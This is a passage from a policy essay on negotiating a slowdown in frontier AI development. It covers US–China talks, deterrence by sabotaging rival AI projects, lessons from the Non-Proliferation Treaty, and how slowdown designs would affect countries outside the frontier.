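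Trump's remarks were inconsistent. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he rejected anything that would control or stifle the technology. Bessent likewise told CNBC that American companies needed to keep their lead. If Trump meant what he said in Shenzhen, the United States is closer to deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma, and verification isn't yet the main obstacle.

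By early December the two leaders were about to meet for the fourth time that year. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports growing contact between the two countries' armed forces and slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but mentions no limit on AI. It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place separately from the summit.

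None of these steps limits the pace of AI development, but they could make a limit easier to negotiate. If officials compare methods for testing models, they may come to agree on what an inspector should measure. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the partial ban on nuclear tests, although the Cuban missile crisis had given them a reason to do both. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic political change can also make agreements possible, because states seek them when they are uncertain about a rival's future. In her account, states that already expect deception choose intensive verification, while those that had relied on informal understandings settle for lighter checks. Washington and Beijing expect deception, so they would presumably need intensive verification.

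### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a way to restrain rivals without their consent, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and covertly spoiling training runs, then attack data centres with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb them. If states expected this response, they would not try.

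Sabotage could make up for weak verification, because a state that suspects a violation could act without proving it to anyone. The threat of sabotage might also make an agreement more attractive, because in the repeated game it lowers *P*, the value of a race in which both sides attack each other's projects. If *P* falls from 1 to −1 when *k* is 4, the minimum *d* required falls from 0.84 to about 0.76.

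Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state that sabotages a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds and guess how close it is. If a state has a 70% chance of noticing such a project in time and a 70% chance of then stopping it, the project still succeeds about half the time. A state that fears it will notice too late has reason to strike early, perhaps against an ordinary commercial data centre.

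Jason Ross Arnold's "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (2025) examines the difficulty of detecting a rival's AI progress. Intelligence agencies can watch chips and buildings, but they may miss a better algorithm. An agreement to limit computing has the same weakness. But inspectors who find something suspicious can ask for an explanation or another visit, while a state relying on sabotage has to choose between attacking and doing nothing.

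Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is fairly easy, and recommend that states make their intentions clear and build data centres away from cities. Those precautions would reduce some of the danger, but the threat of sabotage gives every government a reason to hide its best projects, spread them across several sites or put them underground, which makes them harder to monitor. It also makes it more dangerous for a government to hand over a list of its data centres, because a rival could use the list to choose targets. A government that relied on sabotage would probably have to give up part of that threat before its rival would let inspectors into the rival's own data centres.

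## Who would gain freedom of choice from a slowdown

A slowdown in AI development could give a state more freedom in some choices and less in others. Every government would have more time to decide, and many people who want a slowdown assume that states would regain some control over AI development. But an agreement to slow down would also bind the states that sign it, and might bind some much more tightly than others.

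### Giving up an option and losing one

In March 1921, German officials turned the British steamship *Wimbledon* away from the Kiel Canal because it was carrying munitions for Poland. Germany wanted to stay neutral in Poland's war with Russia, but the Treaty of Versailles required it to open the canal to ships of every nation at peace with it. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923. It refused to treat a treaty as a surrender of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". On this view, a state that promises not to do something is using its freedom.

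There is also a practical argument for this view, which is that binding promises can help the states that make them. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being open to lawsuits helps a company in the same way, because nobody would lend to a borrower they couldn't sue. In the prisoner's dilemma that Abraham and colleagues derive, two countries that can't bind themselves both go fast, and each gets a payoff of 5. If they can bind themselves, each gives up the option of going fast and gets 6, which neither could have got alone.

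The *Wimbledon* case also illustrates the main objection. Germany had signed at Versailles after losing a war, and the Allies were ready to invade if it refused. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention, a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force is now void. Nineteen countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, wanted the rule to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments resisted, and the conference that adopted the convention condemned such pressure only in a separate declaration. A small state that signs an AI agreement because a supplier threatens to withhold chips has therefore probably given valid consent.

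*Ruling the World* (2000), by the political scientist Lloyd Gruber, describes how powerful states can, without threatening anyone, form an arrangement that makes everyone else's existing position worse. Suppose a state's present position is worth 5 to it. Its larger neighbours then form a pact that is worth 4 to the state if it joins and 2 if it stays out. The state joins willingly, but it would have been better off without the pact. To judge how freely it consented, one has to compare membership with its position before the pact as well as with being left out.

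Restraint is also likely to last longer when a state agrees to it than when the state acts under pressure. China never accepted the American chip controls and has spent heavily to get around them. A state that gives up an option in return for something has less reason to evade its promise.

### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good test of these arguments, because about 190 states have joined it even though it gives them unequal rights. Five countries count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material.

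In return, the members without weapons kept the right to civil nuclear power and were promised help in developing it. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but without a deadline. The world had about 38,000 warheads when the treaty came into force in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. The number has since fallen to roughly 12,000.

India helped negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it. It objected that the treaty divided states by whether they had tested a bomb before a set date, and that it let the nuclear powers keep building bombs without compulsory inspections. India's more immediate concern was China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964. Nobody had offered India a security guarantee it trusted. After India's own tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister,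 called the system "nuclear apartheid". Brazil did not join the treaty until 1998. Its ambassador João Augusto de Araújo Castro had argued in the early 1970s that the treaty helped to freeze the distribution of world power.

After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers of nuclear technology formed a group to control exports, and most of them did little civil nuclear business with India until the group exempted it in 2008. India kept its option to build nuclear weapons and could withstand the lost trade, so it acted autonomously in the sense used here. Many smaller states would have lost more by refusing to give up that option than it was worth to them.

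Most states had better reasons to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty than fear of the superpowers. Few wanted a bomb, and they gained a great deal from their neighbours' promises not to build one. Ireland, which had no nuclear ambitions, began the campaign for such a treaty at the United Nations in 1958. Other states were less willing, such as South Korea, which ratified in 1975 under American pressure while secretly working on a weapon.

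The treaty suggests that an unequal agreement can leave weaker states freer than no agreement would, if it restrains something they fear and takes away an option they would hardly have used. It also shows how difficult it is to hold the stronger side to its promises. When the treaty's first 25 years ended in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to demand disarmament in exchange for a shorter renewal.

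Most countries will never train a frontier model, so they would give up little by promising not to train one. They would lose more if an agreement also restricted smaller models or made it harder to use the large models that already exist.

### Three ways to slow AI

An AI slowdown could be a pact among leading companies and democracies that also keeps chips from rivals, an agreement between the United States and China, or a treaty open to every state. The table gives the likely results of each. These results are partly guesses, because no government has negotiated any of the three in detail.

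| | Pact of companies and democracies | US–China agreement | Treaty open to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the pace** | Leading companies and, in practice, Washington | Washington and Beijing | All members on paper, mostly the frontier states in practice |
| **Who may still build** | Members up to the limit, and others that can get chips | The two leaders up to the limit, and others unless the leaders stop them | Everyone up to the limit |
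| **Who keeps access to existing systems** | Customers that the companies and Washington accept | Customers each leader accepts, and anyone with downloaded models | Every member, if the treaty guarantees it |

Amodei's three-step plan is the best-developed version of the first design. He wants "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks restrictions on China could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) says he also wants Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, which would affect countries that are not rivals. Malaysia, for example, hosts many data centres and would presumably have to check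 who rents them.

Being a democracy would not give a country much influence over the pace of AI development. India, for example, has no frontier company, so it would have little to contribute to an agreement on how fast such companies may develop AI. Amodei's three steps also do not guarantee that foreign customers will keep access to the models they already use. After the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, such a guarantee might matter more to them than the pace.

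Chinese commentators describe the plan as containment. Global Times' *Targeting China’s AI* accuses Amodei of wanting to choke off China first and negotiate a slowdown after the gap has widened. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that *China Daily*, another state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. China's minister of state security complained in an official journal that some countries use their lead in AI to restrict others' access to technology in the name of national security, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*.

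These are official sources with an interest in ending the chip controls, but they describe the plan's restrictions fairly accurately. Amodei openly wants China to fall further behind, and China would lose the same options whatever his reasons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty treated the main rivals more evenly. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, and both ended up in the privileged class of nuclear-weapon states.

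*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who argue that Americans who want to slow down AI and Americans who don't are both trying to contain China. This goes too far, because it means no American policy on the pace of AI could count as evidence against the theory. China's own standards agency warns that AI may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware, so Beijing's objection isn't that the dangers are imaginary.

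A US–China agreement would answer much of this objection because China would consent to its own limits. Both governments would gain some freedom to choose how they govern AI, since each could regulate its developers with less fear of falling behind the other. Third countries might also benefit, because the two leaders would have less reason to keep their best systems from everyone else.

But third countries would have no vote. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* describes the channel that Washington and Beijing set up in 2026 as a way for the two to alert each other to serious incidents, so a third country whose hospitals were at risk would have no right to the same warning.

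Other states would also be free to catch up, at least at first. Suppose a country is two years behind, and both leaders drop to half pace while it keeps its own pace. It would catch up after four years if it copied nothing, or after eight if half of its progress came from copying. Neither leader would want to be passed by a third country because it had slowed down, so they would probably try to extend the limit to everyone, most easily by restricting chips. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear technology after India's 1974 test, when both joined the new Nuclear Suppliers Group.

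Open-weight models might also become scarcer. Kumari cites a report that Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025. AI Frontiers suggests that misuse could become harmful enough for China to cut back on publishing its models. An agreement with Washington might well call for such cuts, and states that rely on those models would then lose future versions without having taken part in the negotiations. Beijing would lose some influence by cutting back. At the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes both China and India, Xi Jinping proposed cooperation on open-source AI.

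The third design would let states consent on the most equal terms, but it is the furthest from existing. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for two days in Geneva in July 2026, brought together governments, companies, academics and campaign groups, according to allAfrica (2026). It is a forum for discussion and can't bind anyone. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

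A treaty open to all could still divide countries into two classes, even without naming the classes. Suppose one country has 100,000 advanced chips and another has 10,000. If a treaty lets every country's stock grow by 20% a year, they will have about 249,000 and 25,000 after five years. The gap between them will have grown from 90,000 chips to 224,000, even though both followed the same rule. If the treaty instead capped every country at 100,000, the second country could catch up, but the leader would be much less likely to sign.

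### Views from outside the frontier

Governments outside the United States and China have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in its rules, and have shown less interest in a slowdown. India's position is the most explicit. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reports that sources in India's IT ministry saw no need for the country to pause its research, because the concerns are about frontier models, which India doesn't build. Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar defended every country's freedom to create its own models at the UN the same month.

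The ministry's answer concerns a slowdown in India, which almost nobody had proposed. In CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*, Ravi Venkatesan, who runs an Indian research institute, gives the economic reason against one. He argues that if Indian firms held back, foreign companies would keep selling AI to Indian customers, and only Indian firms and workers would miss the gains. This is a good argument against India slowing down alone, but it doesn't cover a slowdown by American and Chinese developers, which might benefit India because its own developers would have less catching up to do.

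Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, wants India to push for a temporary, verifiable pause, with agreed capability levels that would trigger more testing or a halt. His condition is that the pause must not help American and Chinese companies keep their lead. That will be hard to meet, because any halt at the frontier leaves the best existing models with the companies that built them. A time limit and a promise of access for others during the halt would help.

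European officials worry about both the risks of AI and the economic cost of a slowdown. At the UN, according to Prokerala, German Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul called for common safety requirements for the most capable models and observed that companies in two countries hold most AI patents. British growth plans depend heavily on AI, and MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* quotes a former government adviser as saying "there is no plan B".

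South Africa's leaders want some control over other countries' AI and more AI of their own. President Cyril Ramaphosa asked BRICS in September to create an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). *Africa risks being left behind in AI race, warns Mashatile* (Patel, 2026) reports that two months later his deputy, Paul Mashatile, said Africa had to build and export its own AI rather than remain a consumer. The two aims are compatible if the evaluation applies only to the most capable models. Ahmed Gamal Elsharkawy, an Egyptian AI expert, makes a similar distinction in The Tribune's *Moving faster cannot be only objective as AI models become more autonomous* (2026). He wouldn't slow the adoption of useful AI, but doesn't think speed should be the only aim for autonomous frontier models.

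For Latin America, the strongest case for a slowdown is political. Guilherme Schneider, a consultant on digital governance, writes in Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* that talk of a race makes leaders of middle-income countries look naive or defeatist when they argue for regulating first. Slower development of frontier AI would make that argument easier to win at home. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, told the UN that badly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere. He also said that national laws were not enough, which gives small states a reason to want a treaty even if they have little influence over its terms.

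These speeches and commentaries all come from one autumn, and Indian views are over-represented because India hosted the BRICS summit. The sources don't show what these governments would accept in a negotiation.

### What states would do with the time

If AI development ran at half pace for two years, governments would have one extra year to prepare. That is long enough to train officials, practise changing suppliers and draft a law, but far too short to build a chip industry.

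An extra year from a slowdown would help India only if it also bought or rented many more chips, and that would be harder if the slowdown tightened chip exports. Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that the government is supporting 20 Indian models, and the largest she mentions has 105 billion parameters. By July 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and allocated 9.3 million hours of chip time. That averages about 39,000 hours per project, equivalent to running 54 chips for a month. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million hours for the final training run of V3 alone.

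States would also need inspectors. Signatories of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on the IAEA, which had existed since 1957, yet its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. AI has no comparable agency. Countries outside the frontier could help build one, because Washington and Beijing would each accept their experts more readily than the other's. The IAEA's directors general from 1961 to 2025 came from Sweden, Egypt, Japan and Argentina, none of which has nuclear weapons. Helping to run the inspections would give such countries some influence over an agreement even though they don't set its pace.

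A slowdown does not by itself reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. A ministry with one foreign supplier before a two-year slowdown will still have only one afterwards if nobody looks for another. Switching may even be harder, because two more years of records and staff training will have gone into the same system. Slowing frontier AI development also wouldn't change the contract of the Latin American city Schneider imagines, which buys cameras and policing software from abroad and later finds that challenging the supplier would put its financing and updates at risk.

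Most of the benefits of a slowdown take work to gain, but one does not. If open-weight models stay four months behind the best closed ones while everyone moves at half pace, the gap in capability shrinks to two months of progress at today's speed. Losing access to the best model would then do less harm. The benefit disappears if the slowdown also stops companies from publishing open models or leaves the developers of those models short of chips.

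States can gain some freedom of choice without a slowdown in frontier AI development. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI education company in India, told CNA that the country should adopt general-purpose AI quickly but slow its use in hiring, credit, welfare, healthcare and workplace surveillance, where mistakes can permanently harm people. India could pass such rules now and apply them to both foreign and Indian suppliers, whatever the United States and China decide about the frontier.
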